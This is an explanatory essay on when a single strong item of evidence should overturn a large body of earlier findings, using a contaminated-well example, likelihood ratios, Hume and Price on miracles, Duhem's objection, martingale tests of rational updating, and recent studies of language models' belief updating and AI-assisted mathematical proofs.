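# When one vivid new item overturns a large body of earlier evidence

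## The question and the probability needed to ask it

Belief revision is the changing of opinions in response to new information. Philosophers and statisticians study how people ought to do it, and psychologists and economists study how people actually do it. Artificial intelligence researchers now study both questions in language models, which must reconcile the outputs of search engines, calculators and other programs with answers they were already inclined to give. A difficulty arises in all of these fields when a single new item, often a striking one, contradicts a large body of evidence, meaning all the earlier findings that bear on a claim. The question is whether the item should overturn that body, so that a reasonable person who believed the claim would now believe its opposite.

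### A well with ten clean tests

An inspector has tested a village's drinking well ten times with a cheap kit, and every test has come back clean. Then a laboratory reports that the well is contaminated. Its report names a bacterium and includes a photograph of the colonies that grew from the sample.

Ten of the eleven results favor clean water, but the laboratory result is much stronger evidence than any single kit reading. The kit reads "clean" for 90% of clean samples and 45% of contaminated ones, so it misses nearly half of the contaminated wells. The laboratory reports contamination for 99% of contaminated samples and only 0.1% of clean ones.

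The calculation below makes two assumptions, both of which can be disputed. The first is that the water stayed the same from the first test to the report. The second is that the items are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause and each adds its full strength as evidence.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12 of winning. Prior odds are the odds before anyone counts the new item. For the well, suppose that clean and contaminated were equally probable at the very beginning, so the odds were 1 to 1.

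The strength of an item of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the item is if the claim is true than if it is false. A "clean" reading from the kit has a probability of 90% if the well is clean and 45% if it is not, so its ratio is 2. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the two quantities:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

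One clean reading therefore raises the odds that the water is clean from 1:1 to 2:1, and a second raises them to 4:1. After ten clean readings the odds have doubled ten times, to 1,024:1, and the probability that the well is clean is 99.9%. The report is 990 times more probable if the water is contaminated than if it is clean (99% divided by 0.1%), so it divides the odds by 990. That leaves 1,024:990, or about 1.03:1. The probability that the water is clean is now 51%, almost exactly what it was before the first reading.

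Counting wells gives the same answer without any rule. Imagine two million wells, half of them clean, and follow them through the tests:

| | Clean wells | Contaminated wells |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The kit reads "clean" ten times out of ten | 348,678 | 341 |
| The laboratory then reports contamination | 349 | 337 |

The village's well is one of the 686 in the bottom row, and the evidence doesn't show which one. The middle row also shows why the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A clean well passes all ten tests only 35% of the time, but a contaminated well does so about once in 2,900, so ten passes are strong evidence that a well is clean.

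The report is such strong evidence because the laboratory rarely gives false alarms. If the laboratory caught only 80% of contaminated samples, the ratio would drop from 990 to 800 and the final odds would barely change. The number of earlier tests matters more, because a new item overturns a body of evidence when its ratio exceeds the odds which that evidence has built up. With nine crude tests instead of ten, the final odds would have favored contamination by nearly 2 to 1, while with eleven they would have favored clean water by about 2 to 1.

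The starting odds matter as much as any of this. In a district where one well in ten is bad, the odds that a well is clean start at 9 to 1, and the same eleven items leave them at a little over 9 to 1. Starting odds can be awkward to choose. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the example of an accused person, whose initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the jury thinks of him as a random inhabitant of the world than if it knows he lives in the town where the crime took place. But two people who disagree about the starting odds can still agree about the likelihood ratios, and then they know that only the starting odds are in dispute.

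A related mistake is to confuse how much an item changes the odds with where the odds end up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these incremental and total evidence. The laboratory report is very strong incremental evidence of contamination, but the total evidence gives nearly even odds. Someone who hears "the report makes contamination 990 times likelier" and concludes that the well is almost certainly contaminated has mistaken incremental evidence for total evidence.

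Good had worked on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley, where Alan Turing used the same multiplying factor. He preferred to take its logarithm, so that the weights of separate pieces of evidence could be added. In Turing's unit, the deciban, a ratio of 2 is worth about 3 and a ratio of 10 is worth exactly 10. The ten crude tests come to 30.1 decibans and the report to 29.96. The difference is about a seventh of a deciban, and Good thought that one deciban was about the smallest difference in evidence that human judgment can perceive.

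Even odds that the water is safe do not make it sensible to drink. As Good notes, action usually depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities. A villager who switches to bottled water on the day of the report may be acting on a 49% chance of illness, without having concluded that the ten tests were wrong.

### Strength, vividness, recency and reliability

A reader can easily confuse the strength of the laboratory report with its vividness, its recency or the reliability of its source. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, 990. Good could not see how anything could affect the weight of evidence except the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. If he is right, the other three properties matter only to the extent that they change those probabilities.

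Vividness is how concrete, emotionally interesting and close at hand an item is, roughly as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross defined it in 1980. The photograph of the colonies makes the report vivid, but whether it also makes the report stronger evidence depends on how often such a photograph would turn up if the well were clean. If somebody at the laboratory swapped two bottles, a photograph of the other well's bacteria would be just as vivid. Ten identical entries in an inspector's logbook are dull, but they have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024.

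Recency is harder to separate from strength because "new" can refer either to the order in which a person hears the evidence or to the date of the sample. Good calls the order "not entirely relevant" and advises imagining that the evidence had arrived in some other order. If the report had come first, the odds would have stood at 990 to 1 for contamination. Each clean reading would then have halved them, to 495, 248, 124 and so on, reaching the same near tie after ten readings. A villager who heard the evidence in that order might well describe it as ten clean tests dispelling a scare. The date, however, can properly affect the ratio. If water can go bad, a sample from this week bears on this week's water more directly than one from last spring. A recency effect in the pejorative sense is extra weight given to an item merely because it came last or has a later date.

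Reliability is a property of the source. The source error rate is the chance that a source would produce this report if it were false, whether through mistake, mix-up or deceit, and it is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. A reliable report can still be weak evidence on a given question. If an excellent laboratory certified that the well is twelve metres deep, nobody would learn anything about the bacteria.

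A letter of recommendation shows how people mix these things up. It may be very warm, and its writer may or may not be credible. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describing work with Dale Griffin, argued that people attend mostly to the warmth and adjust too little for the credibility. They become overconfident when an extreme message has thin backing, and underconfident when a moderate message has solid backing. (Tversky used "strength" for the extremeness of the message and "weight" for its credibility. His "strength" is therefore only one ingredient of the likelihood ratio.)

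### Giving way too easily and holding on too long

A villager can misjudge the well in two opposite ways. She can ignore the ten tests and rely only on the report, which gives odds of 990 to 1 for contamination. Or she can treat the report as one more kit test that read "contaminated". The kit gives that reading on 55% of contaminated wells and 10% of clean ones, a ratio of 5.5, so she would still put the odds at about 186 to 1 for clean water. The first error is usually called overreaction, which means changing a belief by more than the likelihood ratio warrants, and the second is called underreaction, which means changing it by less.

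A formula from the economist David Grether can be used to locate the error. It is Bayes' rule with one exponent on the prior odds and another on the likelihood ratio. When both exponents are one, the rule is unchanged. An exponent of one half takes the square root, so a person who gives the earlier tests half weight turns 1,024 into 32 and ends at about 31 to 1 for contamination. A person who gives the report half weight turns 990 into about 31 and ends at about 33 to 1 for clean. A person who gives both half weight ends at nearly even odds, which is the right answer, because the two errors happen to cancel. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018), a review by the economist Daniel Benjamin, uses the formula to organise several decades of experiments and finds that people typically underweight both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio.

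Most experiments have found that people revise their beliefs too little when they get new evidence. Ward Edwards, who helped found this line of research in the 1960s, illustrated this with two urns of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Each red chip favors the mostly red urn by 7 to 3, and each blue chip cancels one red chip. The four remaining red chips together give odds of almost 30 to 1.

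According to Benjamin, people generally update too little, with a few exceptions, one of which closely resembles the well. When the prior odds are extreme and the new signal points against them, people may update too much because they neglect the prior odds. People also tend to interpret new signals as supporting what they already believe, which has the opposite effect. Benjamin conjectured that neglect of the prior odds is the stronger effect when those odds are extreme, but knew of no study that had tested the two against each other.

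Other evidence suggests that the villagers would keep believing the ten tests. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) describes experiments in which people started from even odds and saw single signals of sixteen different strengths. They made too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones, and the switch came at signals that are right about 64% of the time. One reading from the crude kit is equivalent to a signal that is right two times in three, so people should judge it about correctly. The laboratory report is a much stronger signal, so people should underrate it. Extrapolated that far, the curve fitted to these data has the typical person treating a ratio of 990 as about 45, which would leave clean water ahead by more than 20 to 1. But the same researchers found that people also underreact to the number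 of signals, which would reduce the weight they give the ten tests. The experiments do not settle which way a real village would err.

There is more reason to expect the first mistake from language models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured prior weight, the exponent on a model's earlier leaning. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has a prior weight of 1, but on arithmetic problems they found values between 0.20 and 0.65. Even at 0.65, the ten tests would count for a factor of about 90 instead of 1,024. Models also differ from one another. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence moved some models about three times as far as others.

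### Three views of what reason requires

One view is that only the strength of the evidence matters, so a reasoner should apply the likelihood ratio and accept the result even when a single item outweighs ten earlier ones. A more conservative view is that the larger body of evidence should normally prevail, because a lone contradicting item is more often a mistake than a discovery. Others give priority to the newest information, since it may reflect corrections or changes that the older findings could not have included.

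None of these views requires anyone to reject Bayes' rule. They differ on which numbers go into it and who does the calculating. One question is whether the chance of a false report is really 0.1% once swapped bottles are counted as well as faulty chemistry. Others are whether ten readings from one kit count as ten findings or as one finding repeated ten times, and whether the water could have changed since the last test. It also matters how often striking single findings have turned out to be right, and whether the reader, human or machine, can judge a ratio of 990 without being swayed by the photograph or by having read the report last.

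## The case for letting one strong item decide

On the view that only the strength of evidence matters, earlier findings are judged by the sum of their weights on a logarithmic scale like Good's, regardless of how many there are.

On a scale where one unit stands for a factor of ten, each clean reading from the village's kit adds 0.301 units, so ten readings add 3.01. The laboratory's report counts for 3.00 units in the other direction. The number of readings matters only through their total, so a single test with a ratio of 1,024 would have left the village in exactly the same position.

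Many weak results can therefore add up to very little. Suppose the inspector had used a paper strip that reads "clean" for 51% of clean samples and 50% of contaminated ones. A hundred "clean" readings would come to 0.86 units, a factor of about 7. One test that favored contamination by a ratio of 10 would outweigh all of them, although a villager who counted results would see 100 to 1 in favor of clean.

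Counting also makes the conclusion depend on how people record the evidence. The inspector could log ten clean readings or one successful ten-test series. The laboratory could issue one report, or separate ones for the culture, the microscope slide and the bacterium's DNA. The count could change from ten against one to one against three, with no change in the water or in what anyone knows about it. The sum of the logarithms stays the same however people divide the evidence, provided they weigh each part given the parts already counted.

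### Claims that one counterexample refutes

The strength of a single item has no upper limit. A contamination report from a laboratory with one false alarm in a thousand counts for about 3 units, and one from a laboratory with one in a million counts for about 6. If an item could occur only if the claim were false, its ratio is infinite, and no finite amount of supporting evidence can offset it.

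The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this limiting case. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he pointed out an asymmetry in universal claims, those that something holds in every case. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Because an observer can make a mistake, Popper wanted an effect that other people could reproduce before scientists dropped a theory. The chance of a mistake keeps the ratio of any real observation finite, and the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume based the opposing case on that chance.

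In mathematics the chance that the new item is wrong can become very small. The Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939, held that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map whenever its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample, found with help from the AI system Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the computer program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. One valid counterexample refutes the conjecture, however many earlier maps obeyed it.

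### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A second case from 2026 is harder to check by eye. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its flat sides are called facets. Its diameter is the most edges needed to get from any corner to any other by the shortest route. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the diameter never exceeds the number of facets minus the number of dimensions. A cube, with six facets and three dimensions, has a diameter of three and so just meets this limit. This matters because the simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning and allocation problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope.

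Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) with one polytope of 43 dimensions and 86 facets. Two of its corners are more than 43 edges apart, which exceeds Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians had already proved the limit for every polytope of up to three dimensions, but those cases could not outweigh a counterexample to the general claim.

Santos's polytope broke the limit only slightly, so the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture survived. It held that the diameter always stays below some polynomial in the numbers of facets and dimensions, such as the square or cube of the number of facets. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still described it as the area's central open problem in February 2026. On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof. Kalai, who had run an open collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the question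 either way, welcomed the disproof four days later in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

The disproof constructs polytopes whose diameters eventually outgrow every polynomial, but they are so large that nobody will ever inspect one. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the smallest has a dimension of 10 to the power 10<sup>19</sup>, a number with ten billion billion digits. The evidence is a 57-page proof and a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof of this kind reduces every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, accepted the result because of the certificate, without looking at the proof.

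She had good reason to put so much weight on the certificate. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, notes that all three came from the papers without such code. Nearly one in a hundred of the papers without code was therefore retracted within about five weeks. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

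The polynomial Hirsch case shows how strong a single item can be, but there was little for it to overturn. Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way.

### Duhem's objection

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own. A physicist derives a prediction from the hypothesis and many auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the physicist cannot tell which by logic alone.

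Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted, they blamed the assumption that no other planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. This time the error was in Newton's law, which Einstein replaced in 1915.

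The objection applies to both of the strong items discussed so far. The laboratory's report contradicts "the water is clean" only if the bottle came from this well. A Lean certificate also depends on assumptions, which Buzzard's post goes through. The statement in the code must match the statement in the paper. He gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The code must also compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of the real theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for any of it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The checker must also be sound, and Lean has had a soundness bug. But these assumptions are few,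 and a person can investigate each one separately. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the certificates in the Hirsch case cover the refutation itself.

Duhem left the choice of culprit to the physicist's good sense. Bayesians reply that probability can do better, and the philosopher Jon Dorling worked the reply out in 1979. Each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption gains or loses probability according to how strongly it predicted the result. Suppose that a villager gave a 1% chance to a mix-up of bottles, and that half of the other bottles at the laboratory held contaminated water. Her probabilities change like this:

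| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean well, right bottle | 98.9% | 14.3% |
| Clean well, wrong bottle | 1.0% | 71.7% |
| Contaminated well, right bottle | 0.1% | 13.9% |
| Contaminated well, wrong bottle | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The result is probably due to a bottle mix-up, the probability of which rises from 1% to 72%, while the probability that the well is clean drops only from 99.9% to 86%. If a numbered seal had cut the chance of a mix-up to one in 100,000, the probability that the well is clean would have dropped to 51%, as in the original calculation.

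Duhem's point thus weakens the report without changing the rule. Allowing for a mix-up lowers the report's ratio from 990 to about 166, and the villager should then use 166. A critic may answer that she could pick whatever chance of a mix-up protects her earlier belief. The calculation doesn't rule this out, but if she blames the bottle, she must expect a fresh sample from the well to come back clean, and the laboratory can test that.

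### One argument against an army

In his 2007 essay "One Argument Against An Army", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, described a common mistake people make when objections to a well-supported belief arrive one at a time. In his example, people in an imaginary country blame their neighbor for a series of meteor strikes, based on three pieces of evidence. A skeptic objects that the neighbor profits from trade with them. They recite the three pieces, judge that three outweigh one, and keep their belief. Another skeptic objects that the neighbor has no space program, and they recite the same three pieces again. Each time, they feel more confident, although everything new they have heard points the other way.

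The mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the village's kit starts to read "contaminated" after its ten clean readings. Each bad reading should divide the odds for clean water by 5.5, taking them from 1,024 to 186, then to 34, 6 and about 1. After the fifth, the odds should be nearly 5 to 1 for contamination. A villager who answers every bad reading with "but we have ten clean tests" starts from 1,024 each time, so she gets 186 to 1 for clean water all five times and never changes her mind. If she also counts the ten tests again each time she recites them, she grows more confident with every bad reading.

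Someone weighing the evidence can add it all up once from the beginning, or keep a running total and add only what is new. Both methods give the same answer. The mistake is to mix them, counting all the old findings against one new finding and then counting them again against the next. It is fine to recall the old tests, since people forget why they believe things.

Debate audiences can make a related mistake. The essay *piling bounded arguments* describes a listener who gives a claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 and moves to odds of 2 to 4, or 33%. She then raises one objection after another, and the speaker defeats them all. Half an hour of this may impress her, but she should end up very little above 33%, because defeating the objections only restores the argument to the strength it would have had if she had accepted it at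 the outset. The exception is when she expected a good objection to exist, because a well-informed opponent's failure to produce one is then new evidence.

A large body of earlier evidence counts only once. The current odds already reflect it, so a new item has to overcome only those odds.

### Why a rational reasoner can't foresee the direction of her next change

It follows from the same arithmetic that the present probability of a claim equals the average of its possible future probabilities, each weighted by its chance of coming about. Take any test with two outcomes, good and bad:

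expected new probability = P(good) × P(claim if good) + P(bad) × P(claim if bad)

The first product is the probability that the claim is true and the test comes out good, and the second is the probability that it is true and the test comes out bad. Since the test must come out either good or bad, the two add up to the probability that the claim is true, which is the present belief.

After the ten clean tests, and before anyone has sent a bottle to the laboratory, the villager is 99.9% sure her water is safe. By her own figures, there is a 99.8% chance that the laboratory will find no contamination, which would raise her confidence by about a tenth of a percentage point, and a 0.2% chance that it will report contamination, which would lower her confidence by 49 points. She will probably become slightly more confident, but the expected rise and the expected fall, each calculated by multiplying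 the change by its chance, are both 0.096 points and balance exactly.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that a reasoner who expected her estimate to go up would already have raised it. She may be able to predict the size of the next change, since someone who has seen most of the evidence will probably not change her estimate much, but she cannot predict its average direction.

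The rule counts against deciding in advance to explain away a bad report. If a bad result could not lower someone's confidence, a good result should not raise it either. A villager who becomes slightly more confident in the water after each all-clear, but refuses to become much less confident after a contamination report, will grow more confident over time whether or not the water is safe. People are entitled to a confident belief only if they are willing to let one strong item overturn it.

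### Two tests of the rule

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A rational reasoner's beliefs form a martingale, and researchers have built two tests on this fact. Neither test requires knowing the likelihood ratio of any item.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, record a reasoner's probability before and after thinking or reading, over many questions. They then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting probability:

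change = slope × starting probability + constant + error

The slope, called the Martingale score, should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, beliefs that start at 80% rise by five points more, on average, than beliefs that start at 30%. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move toward the middle, which suggests overreaction to new information.

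The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised the other test, the excess-movement statistic. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. If the average future belief equals the present one, the average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty, because both equal the average of the squared new beliefs minus the square of the old one. The statistic is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. A positive value indicates overreaction, because beliefs have moved further than the uncertainty they resolved would justify, and a negative value indicates entrenchment.

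A single history of beliefs can't show whether someone departed from Bayes' rule. The village's ten clean readings raise the belief in clean water from 50% to 99.9%, with a total movement of 0.057, while uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.001. The laboratory's report then lowers the belief to 51%, which adds 0.241 to the movement and returns the uncertainty to 0.25. The villagers followed Bayes' rule at every step, yet their belief moved by almost 0.30 in all with no net reduction in uncertainty. Most villages with ten clean readings never receive such a report, and in their histories the reduction in uncertainty exceeds the movement. The difference between movement and uncertainty reduction should be zero only on average, over many villages.

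The tests can mislead in other ways. A person who ignores all evidence and never changes her mind has a slope of zero and no excess movement, so she passes both tests. Also, the rule averages over the reasoner's own probabilities, while researchers have to average over what actually happens. If villagers are 99% sure that each well is clean when only 80% are, their confidence will fall on average even if they handle every new report correctly, and they will seem to overreact.

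Akke and colleagues found another bias, caused by measurement error. Researchers often have to estimate a belief from what a reasoner writes or does. When one estimate is too high, the next is likely to be lower, so the reasoner seems to have lost confidence when it hasn't. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational reasoner, added noise to the measurements of its beliefs, and obtained a slope of −0.035. Their correction, which uses the previous belief in place of the current one to cancel the shared noise, brought the slope to 0.002. This bias matters when comparing the two teams' findings on language models, since He and colleagues reported entrenchment and Akke and colleagues reported overreaction.

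### When nobody knows the likelihood ratio

The main difficulty with this approach is that people seldom know an item's likelihood ratio. High ratios are especially hard to establish because they depend on errors being very rare. The laboratory's ratio of 990 depends on a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 samples of clean water without a single false alarm. With 300 such samples, it could rule out only rates above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the report's ratio would be 99, and the odds would still favor clean water by about 10 to 1.

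Defenders answer that the body of evidence has the same problem. If the kit reads "clean" for 55% of contaminated samples instead of 45%, the ratio for one reading falls from 2 to 1.64. Because the ten ratios are multiplied together, the odds that the water is clean after ten tests fall from 1,024 to 138. The report would then leave contamination ahead by 7 to 1. A villager who sides with the ten tests has made assumptions about the ratios for both the tests and the report, even if she hasn't written them down.

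They add that a rough figure is often enough. The villager needs to know only whether the report's ratio is above or below the prior odds, and usually a rumor's is clearly below and a checked proof's is clearly above. When the answer is unclear, as with the well, she can say that the evidence leaves the question open and send off another bottle for testing. Counting the results would give her a definite answer, but only by giving a kit reading the same weight as a laboratory culture.

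The two tests help her less. They can show that someone habitually gives too much or too little weight to new information, but only across many beliefs. She has one well and one report, so she still has to estimate the ratio herself.

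## The case for trusting the larger body of evidence

People who side with the larger body of evidence think most readers greatly underestimate the chance that a striking report is false. They think a report that contradicts long experience is more likely to be an error or a lie than a discovery.

Hume gave the classic argument in *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume compares the probability that the man revived, against everything people have observed in every age and country, with the probability that the witness is lying or mistaken. Because everyone has known people to lie or make honest mistakes, he thinks the second is nearly always more probable, and he accepts that explanation. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would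 be the greater miracle.

He also thought that marvelous stories attract false reports. People enjoy being surprised and surprising others, so they spread such stories whether or not they are true. He gave the example of gossip about marriages. If two young people of similar rank met just twice, the whole neighborhood would say they were engaged. People have no comparable motive to invent an ordinary result, such as a tenth clean reading from a village well.

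The philosopher Peter Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with identifying what is now called the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. His example is a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. Suppose the test is right 99.9% of the time, for people with and without the condition. In a population of a billion, 1,000 people have the condition and 999 of them test positive, but so do 999,999 of the others. Only about one positive result in a thousand is correct. Hume's maxim leads to the right conclusion here, because a false result is much more probable than the disease.

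### The winning ticket

Critics answered that people who followed Hume's maxim would reject reports that everyone rightly believes. The clergyman Joseph Butler had made the underlying point in 1736, in the chapter "Of the Supposed Presumption Against a Revelation Considered as Miraculous" of his *Analogy of Religion*. He wrote that before any evidence there is a presumption of "millions to one" against the story of Caesar, or of any other man, yet almost any proof overcomes it.

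Richard Price, the minister who prepared Bayes' work for posthumous publication, used the point against Hume in the 1760s. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and carries nine uncommon stories, such as a man alive in his hundredth year or a woman who has had triplets. A reader who rejected all nine because such events are rarer than newspaper errors would be treating the paper as if it were never right, when it is right six times in nine. The philosopher John Earman reprints Price's essay in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000).

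Price also used lotteries. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and the clerk who takes down the winning number for the newspaper gets it right 99% of the time. The newspaper prints 4,217. By both common sense and arithmetic, the owner of that ticket can be 99% sure that she has won. Hume's maxim would have her doubt it, because the odds against her ticket were 9,999 to 1 and the newspaper is wrong only one time in a hundred. Millican, who works through a lottery of this kind, thinks Hume made the wrong comparison. The chance that matters is not that of any error, but that of an error that produces 4,217, which is much smaller because a careless clerk could have written down any of 9,999 wrong numbers.

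| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ticket 4,217 wins and the paper names it | 0.01% × 99% = 0.0099% |
| Another ticket wins and the paper names 4,217 by mistake | 99.99% × 1% × 1/9,999 = 0.0001% |

The first is 99 times as probable as the second. The newspaper's report has a likelihood ratio of nearly 990,000, a thousand times that of the laboratory's report on the well, even though the clerk's error rate is ten times the laboratory's false-alarm rate.

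How much to believe a report of an improbable event depends on how the witness's errors are spread across the possible reports. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace compared a lottery with an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones. A witness who is wrong one time in ten sees a ball drawn from the urn and announces that it is white. With only two colors, every mistake about a black ball produces a report of a white one. Earman calculates that the ball has only a 1 in 112 chance of being white, whereas the same witness naming the ticket drawn in a lottery would still be 90% credible. Price had overlooked this difference when he held that a witness gives every event the same credibility, however improbable.

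Price did see that motives can concentrate errors on one answer. He noted that people would readily believe that number 1,500 came first out of a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, which is just as likely, because a storyteller has more reason to invent it. Suppose the ticket owner is told that she has won by a prankster instead of the newspaper. If he tells the truth 99 times in 100 and always says she has won when he lies, her chance of having won is about 1%.

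The well is like the urn because the water is either clean or contaminated. The laboratory's report looks as specific as a ticket number because it names a bacterium, but testing a swapped bottle would also have produced a name, probably a common one. The name would strengthen the report if a mix-up were very unlikely to produce it, for example if it matched an unusual strain that a doctor had just found in three sick villagers.

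### A ceiling on what one source can prove

Millican repairs Hume's maxim by narrowing it. For testimony to make an improbable event more probable than not, the chance of a false report of that very event must be smaller than the event's own prior probability. The likelihood ratio leads to nearly the same rule. Its numerator, the probability of the report if the well is contaminated, cannot exceed 1, and its denominator is the source error rate, so

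likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ source error rate

Nothing in the report can raise this limit. Even if a laboratory sequenced every gene of the bacterium and left no doubt about what was in the bottle, the chance that the bottle came from somewhere else would still limit the ratio.

The villager who earlier allowed a 1% chance of a mix-up assumed that only half of them would cause a false alarm. But a laboratory may mostly receive water from wells that somebody already suspects. If nearly every mix-up there causes a false alarm, and false alarms from all causes come to 1%, the report's ratio falls from 990 to 99 and the water is probably clean, with odds of about 10 to 1.

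Even a perfect test of the bottle's contents would raise the ratio only from 99 to 100, while better labeling that halved the false alarms would double it. To overturn odds of 1,024 to 1, a report must come from a source that would produce it falsely less than once in 1,024 times. Against odds of a million to one, the source would have to produce it falsely less than once in a million times.

Several independent sources can together provide stronger evidence than any one of them could alone. If ten such sources are each wrong one time in ten, each has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, but their combined ratio can reach ten billion. A single source could match that only if it erred no more than once in ten billion reports. This is the best reason to trust a large body of evidence over one striking item, but it holds only if the findings are independent. A fault common to all ten would limit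 their combined ratio just as a single source's error rate limits its own.

### Mrs Stewart's telepathy scores

Sometimes stronger data make it more probable that the experiment contained an error. In the section "Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers" of *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. She had a one-in-five chance on each card, so luck alone would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses out of 37,100, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9,410. If the only possibilities are luck and a telepathic ability of the size that best fits her score, the data favor telepathy by a factor of about 10<sup>136</sup>. Jaynes had put the probability of telepathy at about one in ten billion, but a factor that large would outweigh almost any such doubt.

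He still did not believe in it, because there were other possibilities. Someone could have made mistakes in the records. Mrs Stewart could have used a small mirror, or the experimenters could have left out her bad days or invented the results. Jaynes grouped all of these, innocent or not, under "deception", and assumed that they could produce the scores about as easily as real telepathy could. Suppose that the chance of some such deception is only one in a million:

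| | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 99.9999% | practically zero |
| Deception | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| Telepathy | 0.00000001% | 0.01% |

Telepathy becomes a million times more probable, but its probability is still only one in 10,000. Further guesses at the same rate of success would not raise it, since they are equally likely under deception. The one-in-a-million prior probability of deception is only an illustration, but any figure well above one in ten billion would still leave deception more probable than telepathy. Jaynes concluded that publishing sensational data can defeat the publisher's purpose. He credited the observation to Laplace, who had written that people who recite miracles weaken the belief they hope to inspire.

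If the laboratory reported a thousand times more bacteria in the well than anyone had ever found in the district, the villager would have more reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the bottle, unless such a count could easily occur in a real well.

### Arguments that may contain a flaw

Reasoners make mistakes as well as witnesses, so a calculation can't justify more confidence than its own reliability allows. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and the full probability is

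P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the published figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

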